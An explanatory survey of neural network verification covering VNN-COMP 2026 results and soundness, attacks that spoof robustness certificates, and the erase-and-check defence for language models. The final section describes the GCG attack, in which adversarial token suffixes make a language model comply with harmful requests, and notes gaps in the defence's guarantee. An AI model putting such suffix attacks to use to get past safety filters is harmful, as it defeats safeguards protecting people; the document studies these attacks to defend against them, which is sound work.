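Participation fell sharply in 2023 and had almost recovered by 2026. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 edition, one of the eight teams withdrew during the evaluation. The other seven returned in 2026 and were joined by four more: one from the University of New South Wales, one from the University of Kent, a developer with no affiliation, and Konstantin Kaulen, who also helps run the competition.

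Scores from different years are not comparable. The highest possible score in the regular track rose from 1,600 in 2025 to 2,400 in 2026 because the number of benchmarks rose from 16 to 24. The rules on speed, penalties and counterexamples have changed too. Each tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. In 2026, ACT, the tool from New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points instead of the 100 they would have earned if ACT had not entered.

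The number of instances solved on an unchanged benchmark is a better guide to progress. Zhou and colleagues, who work on α,β-CROWN, verified 61% of a small vision transformer benchmark in 2025, and the tool proved 123 instances, or 61.5%, in the 2026 competition. On CIFAR-100, their best combination of methods proved 131 properties, compared with 127 in the 2026 competition. The hardware and time limits may have differed, but there is little sign of progress on either benchmark within a year.

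### The results of 2026

The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table gives each tool's results as Ladner and colleagues report them. "Wrong" includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
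| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. It had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 benchmarks. In the extended track it scored the maximum of 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

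Many benchmarks have become too easy to separate the leading tools. Nine tools solved every instance of one benchmark about a taxiing aircraft, and seven solved every instance of another about engine wear. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck differed mainly on a few benchmarks, especially one on traffic signs.

Kaulen entered SuperSimple to find out how much a basic verifier can do. The tool first searches for a counterexample with a standard gradient attack. If the attack fails, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It ran on the machine without a GPU and solved 1,551 instances, about half of α,β-CROWN's 3,164, but 823 of SuperSimple's came from the safeNLP benchmark.

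SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Elaborate verifiers therefore have most of their advantage in proving properties, since a simple attack already finds most of the counterexamples. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. Kaulen argues that benchmarks that such a simple method nearly solves are of limited value for measuring further progress. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties, but the comparison is unfair because the benchmarks' proposers had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

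### Vibecheck

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote most or all of the code from their instructions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and the work took two months. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques: bound propagation, optimised slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Wehbe and Bak call its branch-and-bound solver "maybe new".

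Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and nobody found a wrong answer among them. It was weaker on some specialised problems. It found 22 counterexamples for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1, while α,β-CROWN found 36. It solved 33 of the 60 instances in the benchmark of certifiably trained networks, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN. In the extended track, it solved 38 of 50 instances in a benchmark built from collision-avoidance networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50.

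Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier Bak published in 2021. It finished eleventh with 58 wrong answers. Comparing the two exaggerates the advantage of the AI-written code, because nnenum runs without a GPU and they entered it in only about half the benchmarks.

The result is strong evidence that an AI system can assemble a competitive verifier from published methods. It is weaker evidence that an AI system can invent better methods, because papers describe nearly all of Vibecheck's techniques and the source code of α,β-CROWN is public. The number of tools is also now a less reliable sign of the field's size, because two people can build a strong verifier in a couple of months.

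### What the tools verify

The benchmarks cover many more applications than image classification. The table shows ten of the 24 in the regular track.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Most instances solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
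| ml4acopf | predicts the flow of power in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| LSNC-ReLU | controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| NN4Sys | helps to run databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifies small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
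| TinyImageNet | classifies small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | recognises road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet16 | classifies full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove a single property for most of them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances, which cover ten properties, within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

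Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, proposed the benchmark on engine wear. The networks take sensor measurements over time and estimate how long a part, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. Some of the properties to be proved require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the expected direction as the measurements shift, or to stay in a given range under certain conditions. Collins wants such proofs because aviation authorities must approve safety-critical functions. It describes the networks as a realistic use for future avionics, so the benchmark is still some way from proving properties of a system in service.

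The power-grid networks predict solutions to an optimisation problem that grid operators face. A verifier must prove that, when demand varies around a known case, the prediction does not violate the physical limits by more than a set tolerance. These limits cover power balance at each junction, transmission line load, generator output, and voltage.

Proofs about controllers often have to cover a whole region of possible states. The quadrotor benchmark tests Lyapunov stability. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy, and if it always falls as the system moves, the system settles down. The verifier must prove that the function falls at every state within a ring-shaped region. Another benchmark, cersyve, requires proofs over the entire state space for nine control tasks with two to six variables each.

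The number of inputs is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. Verifiers solve almost all instances when networks have few inputs, because they can split the input range. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of the weights are zero. Five tools solved all 32 of its instances. VGGNet16 has many parameters and many inputs, but its benchmark contains only 18 instances, and in some of them the attacker may change only one pixel.

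VGGNet16, a 2014 design, joined the competition in 2022 and was still its largest network in 2026. The only text benchmark in the regular track, safeNLP, uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, while language models in common use have billions.

### A more expressive language for properties

Some of these benchmarks had to work around limits in VNN-LIB 1.0. It could not express a condition linking a network's output to its input, so the proposers of the taxiing benchmark added connections that copy the inputs to the output. It also had no sines or cosines, so the proposers of the power-grid benchmark built the physical equations into the network itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), which Ladner and colleagues cite on these limits, nevertheless contrasts verification favourably with machine learning because verification at least has a formal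 language for properties.

The first version also had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict data types. It allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks, such as two networks agreeing. Its developers also supply parsers in C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in the new one. The organisers aim to drop the old version in 2027.

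### How far can we trust the answers?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check for proofs. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the first tool loses 150 points. If no tool finds one, the proof counts as correct, so a false proof receives no penalty when the counterexamples are too hard for the tools to find.

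SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The tool still earned points for 204 proofs, including all 59 in the taxiing benchmark, and lost points for only two wrong answers. ACT's perfect result on the vision transformers is also hard to judge, because the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have made a large advance, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

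Most of the wrong answers in 2026 came from a few tools and problems. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP, where they cancelled out 963 correct answers and reduced its score to 0. If it had given no answer in those 86 cases, it would have scored about 89 points on safeNLP and overtaken PyRAT for third place. The large penalty for wrong answers can therefore change the ranking, although a tool cannot lose more than its score on a benchmark, however many mistakes it makes there.

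SAT ReLU, one of two benchmarks that test soundness directly, encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the right answers are known in advance. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors and CORA its only error on this benchmark.

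SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains instances with counterexamples hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier that claims a proof for such an instance must be wrong, even if no competitor finds the counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances but got the other one wrong, so Vibecheck won the benchmark with 53 correct answers and no mistakes. NeuralSAT got eight wrong. CORA made no mistakes, but it found none of the hidden counterexamples and gave no answer for those instances.

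### Counterexamples near the limit, and rounding

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. Earlier editions of the competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny amount. Suppose a property holds for every x up to 1 but fails at x = 1.00005. One tool could prove the property and another could submit 1.00005 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have accepted both answers.

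Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that reported a proof lose none, so the tolerance cannot make a true property count as false. The organisers acknowledge that results very close to the limit can still depend on how the software rounds.

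Rounding also affects proofs. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. With the usual 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A proof may therefore fail for the program that runs, particularly if the margin is tiny. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only for CPU calculations, and in 2026 they moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

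One alternative is to verify the program that implements the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software. It introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification tasks written in C, and uses it to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. The tasks range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. VGGNet16 has about 800 times as many parameters, so this approach is much further from handling large networks than VNN-COMP's tools are.

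### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For linear constraints, a result called Farkas' lemma makes this easy. In one case of the toy network, both ReLUs are on and the margin is 2.5 − 2x1. A counterexample would need

2.5 − 2x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 1

Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The verifier only needs to record the multipliers, 1 and 2, and a checker can confirm the contradiction with simple arithmetic. The lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. For a proof with many cases, the verifier records multipliers for each case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

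Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It gives an independent guarantee for Marabou's proofs and could let mathematicians and engineers use a neural network verifier within larger computer-checked proofs. VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. Requiring them would have excluded SobolBox's unsound answers and settled the doubt about ACT's.

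### A small field beside software verification

The closest comparison is SV-COMP, the competition for programs that verify ordinary software, which began in 2012. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes a catalogue of over 60 verifiers and 20 test generators, shared by SV-COMP and a related competition for testing tools. VNN-COMP had 13 tools in 2026. The catalogue isn't a list of one year's entrants, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but software verification is clearly the larger field.

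SV-COMP is also ahead in checking proofs. It has tools that validate "correctness witnesses", which are files that help a second program confirm a verifier's result. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026), the organisers have cut the time allowed for validating each witness from 15 minutes to five.

Most of the people who run VNN-COMP also compete in it. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom belong to teams with tools in the competition. To limit the risk of bias, the organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts, and in 2026 they also published the evaluation platform. Teams can now test their tools on their own servers before submitting them, which saves some of the rising cost of cloud machines.

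The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing in 2026. MathWorks makes MATLAB, which CORA and NNV require. The organisers also acknowledge research grants from the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation.

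## Does a certificate make a model more secure?

A certificate rules out every attack up to a stated size on one input. It doesn't show that the model's answer is right, or that the input reached the model unaltered. Researchers disagree about how much security a certificate provides given these two gaps.

### What a certificate leaves open

In a 2025 ICML position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. The first gap is that a certificate does not guarantee a correct prediction. In their example, a classifier that gives every input the same class has certificates of unlimited size, however often it is wrong.

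They call the second gap the paradox of "detection without distinction". A certificate depends only on how the model behaves around the input it receives, not on where that input came from. An attacker who pushes an image far enough into the region of a wrong class can therefore get a certificate for that class.

The linear classifier used earlier to introduce the certified radius, with weights (3, −2, 1) and constant −0.5, shows how this happens. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) has a score of 1.2 and an l-infinity radius of 0.2. If an attacker moves every value by 0.5 in the worst direction, the input becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0) and the score becomes −1.8. The classifier now gives the wrong class, with a larger certified radius of 1.8/6 = 0.3.

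There is a limit to how cheaply an attacker can do this. If two inputs have different classes and certified radii R and R′, then

distance between them ≥ R + R′

Two inputs certified for different classes must be at least as far apart as the sum of their certified radii. Otherwise, some point would lie inside both certified regions and need to have two classes. In the example, the distance of 0.5 equals the sum of the radii, 0.2 and 0.3. An attacker who wants a large certificate for a wrong class must therefore make a larger change than one who only wants a wrong answer.

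Cullen and colleagues worry that a "guaranteed" defence could be "security theater", reassuring users without protecting them. They also find that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes, and raise open questions about computing requirements, the datasets researchers use and the quality of their code.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for ways to run computationally demanding certificates less often and replace the rest with proxies that need less computation. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over inputs instead of for each certified input. An attacker who can choose the inputs may be able to concentrate on those where the proxy is wrong.

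### Spoofed certificates

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the first attack on the certificate as well as the classification. An ordinary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. This one makes a large, smooth change, mostly to brightness, that still looks natural, and searches for an image that the model confidently misclassifies. To fool randomized smoothing, it must make most of the noisy copies of the image vote for the same wrong class.

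The table gives the mean certified l2 radius for unaltered images and for attacked ones, which the model certified as the wrong class.

| Images | Noise level σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
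| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than the unattacked images at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at the lowest of the three noise levels and almost 40% smaller at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, so trying more classes might have produced larger radii.

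The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certificates don't depend on sampling. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, eight large networks correctly classified and certified an average of 28.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and misclassified and certified 32.7% of the attacked images. The results for 2/255 are harder to use because the paper's table implies a success rate of about 50%, while its text gives roughly 15%.

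Those attacks needed large changes. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller ones would work in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. Their attack changes only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects to make the changes harder to see. They tested it on three defences: a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each defence and noise level, they attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly and certified, using l2 limits from 2 to 10.

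In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of length 4, the model gave a wrong class with a certified radius of 1.23. The 2020 attack needed a change of length 13.28 on the same photograph and reached a radius of 1.14. Vo and colleagues certified with 1,000 noisy copies, which can give a radius of at most 1.23 at σ = 0.5, so the model probably assigned every copy to the wrong class. Their change was well above the minimum possible length of 1.63, the sum of the original and final radii. Spread evenly over a full-size photograph, a change of length 4 is less than three brightness steps per value.

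The success rates depend on what counts as success. When any wrong class counted, the attack succeeded on nearly all the photographs against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for the 2020 attack. But according to the paper's appendix, this test counted every photograph that the model no longer certified as the original class, which would include those where it abstained. The stricter test required a certificate for a particular wrong class chosen in advance, and the attack succeeded on over 80% against the same ensemble, compared with just over 20% for the 2020 attack. Both attacks did worse at higher noise levels. Vo and colleagues found DensePure the most effective of the three defences, although at σ = 0.25 the attack's success rate against it still ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change.

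They also asked people to compare their images with those from the 2020 attack. Between 58% and 74% of participants, depending on the limit, found the new images more natural. Both images in each comparison were altered, so the result shows an improvement on the earlier attack but not that people would fail to notice the changes.

An attack that fails to spoof a certificate can still make the model abstain. In the test with a chosen wrong class, changes of length 2 made the single network at σ = 0.5 abstain on 84% of the photographs. An attacker could easily disrupt a system that stops whenever it lacks a certificate.

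Neither attack found an error in a certificate. Every input within the stated radius of the attacked image does receive the same class, as both teams acknowledge. But a large radius doesn't show that the label is correct. A certified prompt filter has the same weakness, since a wrong "harmless" label can be certified as robust just as a correct one can.

### Certificates as a guide for the attacker

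A certificate might also make it easier to find an attack. The position paper's four researchers had tested this earlier with Shijie Liu in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Their attacker uses the certified radius to skip the region where no attack can succeed. Once the attacker has found an input that the model misclassifies, the certificate there gives a distance it can move back towards the original input while the model still gives the wrong class, which makes the change smaller.

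The table compares this, on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps. "Excess" is how far the attack typically went beyond the certified radius, as a percentage of that radius. Sizes, excesses and times are for successful attacks only.

| Images | Attack | Success | Median l2 size | Excess | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
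| MNIST | using certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 0.34 |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | using certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | using certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |

On the two smaller datasets, using certificates reduced the median size of the change by about a tenth and made the attack at least four times as fast. The reduction on ImageNet looks much larger, but the success rates differ so much that the medians are for different sets of photographs. If the attack that uses certificates succeeded mainly on photographs that were easier to attack, its median would be smaller for that reason alone. This attack also did better than PGD on a small MNIST network certified with interval bound propagation, but that test included no other attacks and neither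 of the two was fully tuned.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's owner should release only the predicted class and keep the certificates and vote shares secret. They admit that a determined attacker could still train a substitute model and attack that. Secrecy also does little against the attacker in their experiments, who has access to the model's gradients and could work out the certificates anyway. A certificate is supposed to hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, and in these experiments it did, since all the successful attacks were larger than the certified radius.

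The same results help show how tight the certificates are. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, that distance is therefore between 1 and 1.56 times the certified radius.

The critical papers are not all independent. Paul Montague, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, co-wrote the position paper, the study of certificate-guided attacks and the 2025 spoofing paper. Ghiasi and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, had reached a similar conclusion about spoofing five years earlier.

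### The case for certificates

The fullest defence of the field predates the position paper. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) distinguish two uses of certificates that critics tend to conflate in the objections above. Developers can use them before release to evaluate a model on test images whose correct classes they know, or the system can compute a certificate for each new input during use, when nobody knows the correct class.

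For the first use, the constant classifier is no objection. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so a classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat scores 10%, the same as guessing. Mangal and colleagues prove that

certified accuracy at radius ε ≤ accuracy under any attack of size up to ε

If a model classifies an image correctly and certifies it, no permitted change to the image alters the model's decision. If images of different classes are also at least 2ε apart, no permitted change alters the correct class either, so the model stays correct on that image under any permitted attack. The distance assumption is mild for small radii, and tests on standard datasets support it.

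The theorem concerns the average over all images the model might receive, but developers can measure only a sample. If they test 10,000 images, the certified accuracy they measure is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true average, with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical bound. This holds only if the images the model receives in use, before any attack, resemble the test images.

In the second use, the system answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that its answer is then the one the model would have given to the original input, provided that the attacker changed that input by no more than ε. Spoofing doesn't contradict this, since it relies on larger changes. With the linear classifier, an attacker has to move each value by just over 0.2 to get a wrong answer when there is no check, and by 0.4 when the system demands a certified radius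 of 0.2. This partial protection is worth having, even though it doesn't stop an attacker who can make larger changes.

The check can also reject correct answers. The AD-CERT network for an l-infinity radius of 8/255, for example, classifies 53.69% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but certifies only 35.84%. A system that demanded a certificate at that radius would reject a third of its correct answers even without an attack. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit rejections to make a model less useful. They also consider smoothing and linear relaxation too slow to run on every input, and recommend Lipschitz networks instead.

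Some researchers are optimistic that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a function exists that classifies them all correctly and that a simple Lipschitz check can certify as robust on each image. But Mangal and colleagues say that learning such a function may be impractical, and results for certified training since 2023 still show a large loss of accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255.

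Attackers may not choose these small changes. People have fooled face recognition with specially made eyeglasses, and car vision systems with stickers that make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign. These attacks change a small area by a large amount, so an l2 or l-infinity certificate of the usual size does not cover them. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement, and that nobody can write down a precise definition of "looks the same to a person" for a proof to use. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks. This gives researchers a good reason to study distances, but it gives companies less reason to pay for certificates, because an attacker who can use a sticker does not need an invisible change.

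A certificate is more useful when the danger is an unusual measurement instead of an attacker, because nobody is trying to spoof the certificate and engineers can often state the range of inputs the system should handle. Aviation is the clearest example.

### Do any systems in service rely on certificates?

Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences "are not widely adopted". The published aviation work consists of studies and demonstrations, and none of the projects described here reports a system in service that depends on a robustness certificate. Manufacturers may use such tools without publishing the fact.

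In aviation, "certification" usually means a regulator's approval of an aircraft or a part. A proof about a neural network could be one piece of evidence for such approval but would never be enough alone. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace completed ForMuLA, a project on how formal methods could provide this evidence. According to EASA, they applied proofs and statistical methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment. The network's output is used for maintenance on the ground, so an error would not directly affect the control of an aircraft. The engine-wear benchmark that Collins proposed for VNN-COMP poses the same kind of problem. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs, and it did not recommend a particular tool.

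The results were to feed into MLEAP, a research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis on approving machine learning in aviation. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* still describes a need for research into "efficient and practicable means of compliance", or workable ways for a manufacturer to show that it meets the requirements.

Verifiers have nevertheless found real problems in aircraft networks. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021) applied the verifier Venus to two systems developed by Boeing, establishing conditions under which they operate safely and finding counterexamples where they may not. In 2023 Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou on a collision-avoidance network. According to Collins slides on the website of SoS-VO (2023), a network for security researchers, the aircraft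 always turned away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which the developers had not intended. A proof attempt that produces a counterexample can therefore help during design, even if the finished system never receives a certificate.

Later work is closer to industrial practice. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu uses a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points, to describe the conditions in which a network should operate. A box that gives each measurement its own range would include combinations that never occur, and a network might fail on those without posing any danger. A 2025 tutorial talk, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, uses networks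 that estimate an aircraft's braking distance as its example.

Commercial evidence is more limited outside aviation. SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing at VNN-COMP 2026, which shows that companies are interested in verification, but not that any customer relies on a certificate to keep a system safe.

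## What does erasing tokens from a prompt certify?

An attacker who adds text to a harmful request usually leaves the request itself in the prompt, so a defender who deletes the right tokens recovers it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used this observation to build a procedure called erase-and-check, which they describe as the first defence against adversarial prompts with a certified guarantee. Aounon Kumar had earlier led one of the 2020 papers on the limits of randomized smoothing, and he brought the idea of a certificate from images to language models.

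Kumar and colleagues had in mind the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses a model's gradients to choose a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request. Kumar and colleagues reported that suffixes of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5. A reader would notice the nonsense, but the attacker writes the prompt and doesn't need to hide it from anyone. The threat model therefore limits how many tokens the attacker adds but not which tokens they are.

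### The procedure and its proof

Erase-and-check uses a safety filter and a limit d on how many tokens it erases. In its simplest form, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt; otherwise, the language model receives it.

In Kumar and colleagues' example, six nonsense words follow a request for instructions on making an explosive. With d = 10 and each word counted as one token, the filter checks eleven versions of the prompt. The version with the last six words erased is the original request, and if the filter flags it, the attack fails.

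In general, let P be the harmful request and α the attacker's suffix, with length |α| at most d. Let E_i be the attacked prompt without its last i tokens. When i = |α|, E_i is P. The procedure checks this version, so if the filter flags P, the procedure rejects P + α. This holds whatever tokens α contains. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 checks cover all of the about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of length 20.

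Some filters give different answers when they run twice on the same text. For these the guarantee becomes a statement about probabilities:

P(erase-and-check rejects P + α) ≥ P(filter flags P), whenever |α| ≤ d

Over a set of harmful requests, the detection rate under attack is therefore never lower than the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack, so developers can measure certified accuracy without running any attacks. This accuracy is the same for every d, whereas in randomized smoothing it falls as the radius grows. With erase-and-check, a larger d increases running time and false alarms instead.

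The certificate is strong because one flagged version is enough to reject the prompt. If the procedure took a majority vote over the erased versions, as smoothing does over noisy copies, it could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. The same rule also limits the guarantee to harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues do not certify harmless prompts, because few users would want their own prompts rejected. That reasoning is weaker when an assistant reads web pages or documents written by other people, since an outsider could plant a sentence there to trigger a rejection.

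The proof also assumes that the attacked prompt divides into the tokens of P followed by those of α. A service that receives plain text must tokenize it, and an added letter can merge with the last word of the request into a single token. Erasing tokens then gives a prompt close to P, but not P. The filter would probably still flag it, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### How many checks does a prompt need?

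The same argument works when the attacker adds tokens elsewhere, provided the procedure erases tokens in the corresponding places. If the attacker inserts one block in the middle of the request, the procedure must erase every possible block of up to d tokens. If the attacker scatters tokens throughout, it must erase every possible set of up to d tokens. In each case one of the erased versions is the original request. For a prompt of n tokens, including the attacker's, the number of checks is

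suffix: 1 + d

one block: 1 + Σ (n − j + 1), for j from 1 to d

scattered tokens: 1 + Σ C(n, j), for j from 1 to d

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of n. The table gives the counts for a prompt of 40 tokens, with the time needed if the checks run one after another. The times use two speeds from *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which introduces a small filter that takes 37.6 milliseconds per prompt and compares it with Llama Guard 2, a filter built on a language model, at 255 milliseconds.

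| Added tokens | d | Checks | Small filter | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | 21 | 0.8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 611 | 23 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| Scattered | 3 | 10,701 | 6.7 minutes | 45 minutes |

Running many checks at once on a GPU saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Longer prompts make the difference between attack types much larger. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a suffix still needs 21 checks, but one block needs 19,811 and three scattered tokens need about 167 million. The number of checks for k blocks grows roughly as (nd)^k.

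Erase-and-check needs only one more check for each extra token of adversarial suffix it protects against. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a different defence, says that the computation erase-and-check needs grows exponentially, but this is true of adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt, not of a suffix. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that used scattered tokens, and included that case to show that the framework could cover future threats.

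### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The first was Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and to choose "not harmful" if a request was unclear, too short or incomplete. That last instruction matters because most erased versions are fragments. Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a dataset that Zou and colleagues had made for their attack. The second filter was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they trained on 400 of those requests and 400 harmless ones. They added erased versions of the harmless prompts to the training data so that it would learn not to flag fragments. DistilBERT flagged all 120 remaining harmful requests.

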